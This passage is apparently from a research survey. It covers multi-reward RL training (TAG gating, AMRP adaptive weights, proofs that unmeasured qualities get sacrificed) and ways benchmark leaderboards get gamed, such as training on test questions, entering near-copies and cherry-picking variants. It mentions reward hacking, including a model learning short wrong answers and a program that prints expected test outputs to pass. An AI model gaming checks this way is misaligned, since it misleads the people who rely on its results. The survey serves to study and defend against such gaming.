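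The trained copy has to write the responses for this comparison because the starting model almost never writes the shortcut, so its text would show little about how much the copy has changed. When Li and colleagues measured the 4B brevity runs on the starting model's text instead, brevity scored 0.15 and correctness 0.68, which would have made brevity the anchor.

With the anchor *R*_anchor chosen, the combined reward is

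*R*_TAG = *R*_anchor × (1 + Σₖ λₖ*R*ₖ) / (1 + Σₖ λₖ)

where the sums run over the other rewards, and λₖ sets how much each one matters. With correctness as the anchor, one auxiliary reward and λ = 1, a wrong answer earns 0, a correct long answer earns 0.5 and a correct short answer earns 1. The gate works like the conditioned rewards that Liu and colleagues used. TAG adds the test for choosing the anchor and a proof about where training ends.

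In the three-action model, the easy action now earns η on average, and the hard action earns η + (1 − η)ρ/(1 + λ). With η = 0.1, ρ = 0.9 and λ = 1, these are 0.10 and 0.51. Li and colleagues prove that GRPO's average update leads to the hard action from any starting policy if η is below 1 and ρ and λ are above 0. In the earlier example, the hard action reached 99% after 395 updates. Under the summed reward, the easy action had taken 10,235 updates to reach that level.

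With real models, TAG kept most of the accuracy and some of the brevity. On the 4B model, pass@4 fell from 0.634 to 0.581 and the average response shrank from 310 tokens to 175. The choice of λ mattered little. As λ ranged from 0.25 to 4 on the 1.7B model, single-attempt accuracy stayed between 25.4% and 28.2%, compared with 31.0% for correctness alone and 11.9% for the sum. With correctness, brevity and negative answers all rewarded, the 4B model reached 45.2% under TAG and 1.8% under the sum.

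However, TAG also led to more responses that were both short and wrong. On the 4B model, they made up 37% of responses, compared with 8% after training on correctness alone. These responses received no reward, so the model seems to have learned to answer briefly on problems it could solve and then done the same on problems it couldn't. A user may prefer a wrong answer to be short, but some of those problems might have needed more reasoning.

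### Where the gate can fail

Any flaw in a gate's anchor carries over to the combined reward. Suppose the tests for a programming task let through a program that just prints the expected outputs. TAG would give that program full credit, plus a bonus if it ran quickly. The experiments used the correctness check both as the anchor and as the measure of success, so a flaw in it would not have shown up in the results.

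The test for choosing an anchor can also pick the wrong reward, because it measures how unusual the rewarded behaviour is for the starting model, not whether the reward is trustworthy. In the three-action model, a copy that learns one action completely has moved a distance of −log *p*, where *p* is that action's starting probability. If the policy starts with 5% on the easy action and 45% on the hard one, the distances are 3.0 and 0.8, and the test picks correctness. If those starting probabilities are swapped, it picks brevity.

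This test is biased toward rewards that barely change the policy. If the starting model already passes a format check almost every time, training on that check alone teaches it little, so the check could become the anchor and correctness would count only as an extra. Developers who already know which reward is primary can avoid this by choosing the anchor themselves.

The evidence comes from an October 2026 preprint that uses synthetic auxiliary rewards. The reward for negative answers is deliberately flawed, and few developers would give a hard 200-token limit the same weight as correctness. Learned reward models produce graded scores, which the theorem doesn't cover. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that TAG needs a single primary reward, so it doesn't apply when two qualities matter equally.

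### Adaptive weights aim for balance

Yuan and colleagues found a similar collapse, but their remedy, an adaptive weighting method called AMRP, gives no score permanent priority. Qwen3-4B's accuracy on AIME, the hardest of their three mathematics tests, fell from 26.0% to 6.8% after training with equal weights but rose to 32.0% with AMRP. These results don't contradict the theorem, which assumes the rule stays the same during training.

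Adapting the weights was not enough by itself to improve accuracy. A simpler method called DRBO, in the version that gives more weight to lower scores, averaged 43.5% accuracy across the three tests, well below the untrained model. Removing any one of the three signals in AMRP's formula lowered its average from 60.7% to between 56.3% and 57.1%.

The training algorithm also made a large difference. With equal weights, average accuracy was 37.5% under GRPO but 54.3% under PPO. PPO may have optimized the easy rewards less strongly, since format compliance reached 53% under PPO, compared with 94% under GRPO.

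AMRP pursues balance between the scores, which isn't the same as protecting correctness. Its formula can be applied to the three-action model with η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, on the assumption that neither average is changing:

- If the policy always takes the easy action, correctness averages 0.10 and brevity 1.00. AMRP gives correctness about 94 times as much weight as brevity, so the hard action earns more.
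- If the policy always takes the hard action, correctness averages 0.91 and brevity 0.10. AMRP gives brevity about 53 times as much weight, so the easy action earns more.

The two actions earn the same reward when the policy takes each about half the time. The policy's true reward is then about 0.52, which is higher than the sum's 0.19 but well below 0.83. This calculation ignores GRPO's standardising, which would shift the balance point.

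Balancing rewards requires little sacrifice when a good response can earn all of them. In the mathematics runs of Yuan and colleagues, responses could be up to 3,000 tokens long, which left room for a correct, well-formatted answer to most problems. If negative answers were also rewarded, AMRP would treat a correct policy as neglecting that reward and would keep raising its weight. Li and colleagues did not test AMRP, and Yuan and colleagues leave strongly conflicting rewards to future work. Their main comparison also has no run trained on accuracy alone, so it doesn't show how much the format and length rewards lowered accuracy under AMRP.

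### Qualities that no score measures

Gates and adaptive weights can protect only the qualities that some score measures. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies what happens to unmeasured qualities. In its model, the reward measures only some of the qualities of the world that people care about. Resources are limited, so improving one quality eventually requires giving up some of another.

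One proof shows that if training settles on a final state, every unmeasured quality ends at its lowest possible value. If one were above its minimum, the system could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise a measured quality. The reward would increase, so the state couldn't have been final.

Their example is a system that recommends content. People value the sum of ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, but the reward measures only the first two. The squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. With invented starting values and a minimum of 0 for each quality, the results are:

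| State | Ad revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Measured sum | True sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| Best for people | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End of training | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Training helps at first, because the two measured qualities start out low. After the true sum peaks, each further gain in the measured sum is smaller than the loss it causes in diversity and well-being.

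A second theorem gives the conditions under which the true value eventually falls below any given level. Moving far enough in any direction must lead to an impossible or undesirable state, and at least one unmeasured quality must be able to fall far enough. The theorem holds for every continuous rule that rewards an increase in any measured quality, so no choice of positive weights in a sum can prevent the loss. The minimum doesn't reward every such increase, but the system can still raise it by giving up some diversity to improve both measured qualities at once.

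A threshold removes the pressure once the measured qualities reach it. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists the paper among works that discuss limiting optimisation to protect against badly specified objectives.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also suggest changing the reward during training. At each stage, the designer measures the qualities where a small improvement is worth most relative to the resources it uses. In the example, that value is 1/(2*s*) for a quality at level *s*, or 0.17 at level 3 and 0.08 at level 6, so the designer should start by rewarding ad revenue and engagement. When all four qualities reach 5, the values are equal and the designer should stop. This works only if the system wastes no resources and changes slowly enough for people to respond. The designer also needs to know roughly how the unmeasured qualities are changing, for instance by reading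 samples of the output.

In the model, qualities always compete for resources, but in language models one can support another. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, no score rewarded written reasoning, yet the 4B model trained on correctness alone wrote about 310 tokens per response, presumably because the reasoning helped it find the answer. The reasoning disappeared when they added a reward for brevity, which competed with it directly.

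## How easily can a leaderboard built from many benchmarks be gamed?

Developers competing for first place optimize against a leaderboard's ranking rule, much as training optimizes a model against a combined reward. They can train a model on the test questions, enter many variants, or influence which tests count. Training on the test questions helps less when models are ranked by mean win rate than when they are ranked by average score, but developers can exploit mean win rate by entering extra models.

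### Training on the test as bribery

*How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) extends the comparison between benchmarks and voters to cheating. A developer who trains a model on a benchmark's questions moves it up that benchmark's ranking and leaves the order of the other models unchanged. Voting theorists call this shift bribery. In the paper's version, the price of bribing a voter is the same however far the model moves, so the developer has no reason to stop short of first place.

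A leaderboard's instance-level robustness is the smallest number of benchmarks on which a developer must train a given model for it to come first, counting ties as first. An invented leaderboard shows how it depends on the rule:

| Model | Olympiad maths | Coding | Reading | Logic | Total | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 3.05 | 11 |
| Q | 0.32 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 2.95 | 8 |
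| R | 0.25 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 2.84 | 4 |
| T | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 2.75 | 1 |

Suppose T's developer wants first place, and training on a benchmark raises T's score on it to 1. The possible gains are 0.70 in maths, 0.20 in coding, 0.18 in reading and 0.17 in logic. With *m* benchmarks, training on *k* of them is enough under the arithmetic mean if

sum of the *k* largest gains ≥ *m* × (leader's mean − T's mean)

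The right-hand side is 4 × 0.075 = 0.30, so training on maths alone puts T first.

Mean win rate gives the same order as the Borda count when there are no ties, so we can count in points. Training on a benchmark earns T one point for each model it overtakes and costs each of those models one point. T's gap to a rival X therefore shrinks by

*q*(X) = number of models T overtakes + 1 if X is one of them

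T comes first if, for every rival, the values of *q* on the chosen benchmarks add up to at least that rival's lead over T. P leads T by 10 points. Training on maths cuts that lead by 3 points, because T already beats R there, and training on any other benchmark cuts it by 4. Training on two benchmarks cuts it by at most 8, so T needs three. Training on coding, reading and logic puts T ahead of P, Q and R.

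Gaming pairwise majority or the median score requires training on two benchmarks. Under pairwise majority, a model that comes first on half the benchmarks can't lose to any rival, so training on half of them is always enough. Half is also enough under the median, because a model with perfect scores on half the benchmarks has a median that no rival can exceed.

### What the measurements show

Gordienko and colleagues calculated the robustness for every model on two real leaderboards. BIG-Bench Hard (BBH) is a set of reasoning tasks, and MMLU is a set of exam subjects. The table gives the result for the median model:

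| Rule | BBH: 24 tasks, 4,507 models | MMLU: 57 subjects, 22 models |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 13 (54%) | 16 (28%) |
| Median | 12 (50%) | 23 (40%) |
| Pairwise majority | 12 (50%) | 29 (51%) |
| Mean win rate | 22 (92%) | 44.5 (78%) |

On MMLU, 7 of the 22 models could each reach first place by training on ten subjects or fewer if the ranking uses the mean, but only 2 could if it uses mean win rate. Both counts include the model that already leads.

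However, the developers most tempted to cheat probably already have a model near the top, so the median model is a poor guide to the threat. For the quarter of models with the highest mean scores, the typical number on MMLU is 6.5 subjects if the leaderboard ranks by mean score and 21 if it ranks by mean win rate. On BBH, the corresponding figures are 9 and 18 tasks. Many BBH entries are variants from the same account, and keeping only the best model from each account lowers these figures to 7 and 13.

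The comparison also assumes that training produces a perfect score, never harms other scores and affects no other model. Gordienko and colleagues acknowledge that this favours the developer. Assuming a perfect score also favours some rules over others. If training could add at most 0.12 to any of T's scores, T would need to train on three benchmarks under the mean instead of one. It would still need three under mean win rate, because 0.12 is enough for first place on every benchmark. The mean is easiest to game when a model has a lot of room to improve on a benchmark and leaked questions let it reach a perfect score.

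Mean win rate isn't always harder to manipulate than the mean, even when the manipulated scores are perfect. Among the five candidates from earlier sections, C ties with B on the Borda count if it gets a perfect brevity score, but it needs perfect scores on two qualities to lead the sum. For 15 of the 4,507 models on BBH, manipulating mean win rate required fewer tasks than manipulating the mean.

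### What NP-hardness protects against

Gordienko and colleagues prove that choosing the cheapest set of benchmarks to train on is NP-hard under the Borda count and mean win rate, so no known method is fast in every case. This sounds like a security guarantee, but it gives a real leaderboard little protection:

- The proof concerns the worst case. Gordienko and colleagues found the exact minimum for every model on both leaderboards, and the whole analysis took a laptop no more than two hours.
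- A developer doesn't need the exact minimum. When all benchmarks cost the same, a fast algorithm finds a set no larger than 1.5 times the minimum plus one.
- The difficulty lies in choosing the benchmarks. Once a developer has a list, the proof does nothing to make the training harder or easier to detect.

The number of benchmarks is a better measure of protection against gaming, because training on more of them takes more resources and leaves more evidence. If the leaderboard uses the arithmetic mean and every benchmark takes the same resources to train on, a developer can easily choose which ones to target by sorting them by how much each would raise the score.

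### Entering extra models

The robustness figures apply to a fixed set of candidates. But under mean win rate, adding a candidate can reverse the order of two others, so a developer can move up the leaderboard by adding candidates, without touching the test questions.

In the invented leaderboard, Q trails P by 11 points to 8. Q's developer then enters four near-copies of it, each 0.01 worse on every benchmark. Q beats each copy on all four benchmarks and gains 16 points. P beats each copy on maths, coding and logic but loses to it on reading, so P gains only 12. Q now leads by 24 to 23.

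If Q beats P on *a* benchmarks, each near-copy placed just below Q cuts P's lead by *a* points. With enough copies, Q can overtake every rival except those that match or beat it on every benchmark.

Small leaderboards are the easiest to game. On the MMLU leaderboard, a lead of 0.01 in mean win rate equals about 12 points. Adding one near-copy can close that gap if the challenger beats the leader on 12 subjects. On BBH, which has 4,507 models, the same lead equals about 1,080 points, and a challenger that beats the leader on half the tasks would need about 90 near-copies to close it.

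Organisers can prevent this by calculating win rates against a fixed set of models, or by counting one model per developer. Gordienko and colleagues report that Stanford's HELM project instead switched its HELM Capabilities leaderboard to mean scores in 2025, partly because win rates depend on which models are present. The switch protects against near-copies but makes it easier to reach first place by training on a few benchmarks.

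### Keeping the best of many submissions

A developer can also test several variants and publish only the highest-scoring one. This works under any rule if the scores are noisy. The highest of 10 equally good variants scores on average 1.5 standard deviations above their true level, and the highest of 27 scores about 2.0 above it.

The best-documented case of gaming is Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes instead of benchmarks. A user writes a prompt, sees responses from two anonymous models and picks the better one. The site fits a Bradley-Terry model to the votes to give each AI model a score. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined data from 2 million votes and found that some companies had tested many unreleased variants at once. Meta tested 27 in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and Google tested 10.

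To see how much this could raise a score, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. They also simulated testing more variants, but their paper gives inconsistent figures for the gain, about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 from 20 in another.

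The site's operator, Arena, disputes much of this. It says the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores, and estimates the real gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. It also points out that the identical copies' margins of error overlap, so the difference between their scores is noise. That is correct, but the bias comes from picking the highest of several noisy scores. Arena's stronger argument is that a published model keeps collecting votes, so an advantage due to luck fades.

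Fresh votes don't remove the advantage of tailoring a model to Arena's voters. In April 2025, Arena said that Meta's Llama 4 Maverick entry was a version customised for human preference (quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, 2025). Arena said Meta should have made this clearer, and it added the publicly available version to the site itself. Arena also argues that helping companies find their best model is good. Willison objects that letting companies discard low scores without publishing them encourages gaming and hides useful information about how reliably a company builds good models.

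Testing variants also gives a company more user prompts to train on. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a fixed training budget from 0 to 70%, a model's win rate on ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena replies that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge, so the result doesn't show what would happen on Chatbot Arena. Singh and colleagues note a 98.6% correlation between the two, but this may not hold for models trained on Arena data.

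Both sides have a stake in the dispute, since several of the study's researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and Arena is defending its own product. They also disagree about whether the practice was secret. Arena says that it published its testing policy in March 2024 and that any company could submit variants, but it promised to say explicitly in future that multiple variants are allowed.

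Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) still lets a company test several unreleased variants, see the results privately and withdraw a model. If the company releases one, Arena now marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. The new votes address lucky scores, but companies still have an incentive to pick the variant that Arena's voters prefer. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to go further by publishing every score permanently and limiting private variants, for example to three at a time per company.

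### Choosing which metrics count

Whoever picks the metrics can also influence which model wins. If the invented leaderboard included only reading, Q would win without any change to the models. Organisers often have to shorten a suite because running hundreds of tests is expensive. BIG-bench Lite, for example, keeps 24 of BIG-bench's more than 200 tasks.

*Metritocracy* (Procaccia, Schiffer and colleagues, 2025) proposes two tests of whether a subset of metrics represents the full suite. One of them, positional representation, ensures that no model loses too many of its high rankings. For a chosen group size *g*, a model that ranks in the top *r* on at least *ℓ* × *g* metrics in the full suite must rank in the top *r* on at least *ℓ* metrics in the subset, for every *r*. If *g* is 10 and a model comes first on 23 of 100 metrics, it must come first on at least two of the selected metrics.

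A greedy algorithm finds such a subset:

1. For each model, go through its places from best to worst and put them into groups of *g*.
2. Select the metric that covers the most groups not yet covered.
3. Repeat until the selected metrics cover every group.

However, a biased organiser could satisfy this test while favouring one model, since a model that came first on 23 metrics out of 100 could come first on every selected metric. Positional proportionality prevents this by requiring that the share of metrics on which a model ranks in the top *r* differ by at most ε between the subset and the full suite. If ε is 0.04 and a model comes first on 20% of the full suite, it must come first on 16% to 24% of the subset.

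This also limits changes in mean win rate. With *M* models and no ties, a model's mean win rate is the average, over *r* from 1 to *M* − 1, of the share of metrics on which it ranks in the top *r*. If each share changes by at most ε, so does the average. If ε is 0.04, two models can't swap places if their mean win rates differ by more than 0.08.

A representative subset has the same faults as the full suite. If the full suite counts accuracy four times, the subset will overweight accuracy just as much. A developer trying to game a smaller suite also has fewer benchmarks to train on. If gaming it still required training on 78% of the metrics, as on MMLU, a developer would need to train on about 9 metrics in a subset of 12, compared with 44.5 on MMLU.

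### Representing different users

A leaderboard based on votes can also favour developers who cater to the majority. In *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues (2026) give an example with six models, *a* to *f*. Sixty percent of users rank them in alphabetical order and 40% in reverse. A Bradley-Terry leaderboard puts *a*, *b* and *c* in the top three, although the 40% like those models least.

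Haghtalab and colleagues propose local stability, which requires that, for every *k*, at most 1/*k* of users prefer some model outside the top *k* to every model inside it. The example breaks this rule at *k* = 3, because 40% of users prefer *f* to all of the top three. The rule also prevents near-copies of *a* from filling the top three, since the same 40% would still prefer *f*.

Tests of the idea used simulated users based on real Arena votes in 20 categories of prompt. When users within a category had similar tastes, the Bradley-Terry ranking broke the rule for the top four and top five, while two new methods satisfied it at every cutoff. Only one of the two methods has a proven guarantee, and that guarantee is much weaker than the rule. It raises the limit from 1/*k* to at least 64/*k*, which rules out nothing in a top ten.

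Local stability was not designed to stop manipulation, and it could help organised voters. If just over 10% of accounts always preferred one model to all others, an exactly stable leaderboard would have to put that model in its top ten.

### Secret, varied and random metrics

Developers can tailor a model to a test more easily when they know the test in advance. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2018) discusses several ways to keep people from having that knowledge, mostly with examples from schools, companies and public policy. The paper offers arguments but no experiments.

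A varied set of metrics is harder to game because different metrics usually reward different behaviour. But Manheim warns that the combination is also harder for its designers to understand, so they may not foresee how people will exploit it.

Secret metrics prevent direct gaming until people infer them from the results or someone leaks them. Manheim therefore recommends using a secret metric once and then replacing it, as schools do with exam questions. Secrecy also makes a ranking harder to trust. *The Leaderboard Illusion* describes a case in which outsiders couldn't see how many variants a company had tested. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) counts Chatbot Arena among evaluators that hide part of their process, and warns that models can still overfit to the topics and formats popular there.

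Organisers can make a leaderboard harder to game by choosing metrics at random, even if the list of possible metrics is public. Suppose the organisers of the invented leaderboard announce that they will draw two of the four benchmarks after submissions close and rank models by their mean score on those two. If T trains only on maths, it wins with the three possible pairs that include maths and loses with the other three. To win with every pair, it must train on three benchmarks instead of one.

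Manheim notes that random weights match the designers' real priorities less closely, and that people may consider them unfair. If organisers instead choose the weights after seeing the results, they can favour a particular competitor. To prevent this, Manheim proposes fixing the random procedure in advance and running it at the end. Either way, choosing the weights late delays feedback, which makes the metric less useful to developers who want to improve their models honestly.

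Secrecy and randomness work best against training on known questions. They don't stop a developer from entering 27 variants and keeping the best one, because the developer needs only the final scores to do that. Limiting private submissions reduces the number of variants a developer can try, and publishing every result lets readers see how many attempts a high score took.
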